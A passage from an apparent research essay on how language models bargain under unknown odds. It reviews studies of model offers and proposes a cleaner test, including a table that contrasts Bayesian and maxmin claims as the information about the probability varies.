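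A model's offers could also depend heavily on whom it was playing for. Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself but about 20 percent when it advised a person. A fixed attitude to unknown odds can't explain this difference, since the model had equally little information about the responder in both cases. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite makes some too generous.

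They also conclude from the models' explanations that copying the published experiments played little or no role. I put limited weight on this conclusion because, as they warn, a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of how it reached its offer.

### Testing for ambiguity directly

None of the three bargaining studies compares models that know the odds with models that don't, so we can't tell how much of the models' behavior is a response to ambiguity. Liang and Xu varied the seller's chance of facing a high-demand buyer from 30 to 70 percent, but they always told the seller the figure. Cosentino and colleagues varied who knew the other side's priorities. Araujo and Uhlig varied the stakes and the identity of the players.

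The partial-knowledge claim game would allow a cleaner test. The counterpart would be a program that claims 70 with probability *p* and otherwise claims 50. Every model would face the same payoffs, and only the information about *p* would change.

| What the model learns about *p* | Claim by a Bayesian who uses the midpoint | Claim by a maxmin agent |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.3 | 50 | 50 |
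| It is exactly 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| It is between 0.25 and 0.35 | 50 | 50 |
| It is between 0.1 and 0.5 | 50 | 30 |
| A computer picked it from 0.1 to 0.5, all values equally likely | 50 | 50 |

The first two rows check that the model understands the game. The fourth row tests for ambiguity aversion. A model that claims 30 in the fourth row and 50 in the third and fifth is acting like a maxmin agent with a sensible credal set. If it claims 30 in all three, it is probably reacting to any mention of a range, whether or not the range matters.

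The researchers should use many stories and payoffs, so that a model can't just recognize the problem, and compare results across those versions instead of counting repeated runs of one prompt. They should also describe the counterpart the same way throughout, since Araujo and Uhlig's results show how much a label can matter. The test should include current models, because most of the evidence so far comes from models at least a year old.

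A second experiment could have pairs of models bargain over an asset, as the people in Heidelberg did. Nobody in Heidelberg knew the odds that the asset would pay out, but in this experiment half of the pairs would. The comparison would be inexpensive to run with models, and with 100 varied negotiations in each group, a gap of 20 percentage points in how often negotiations fail would be easy to detect.
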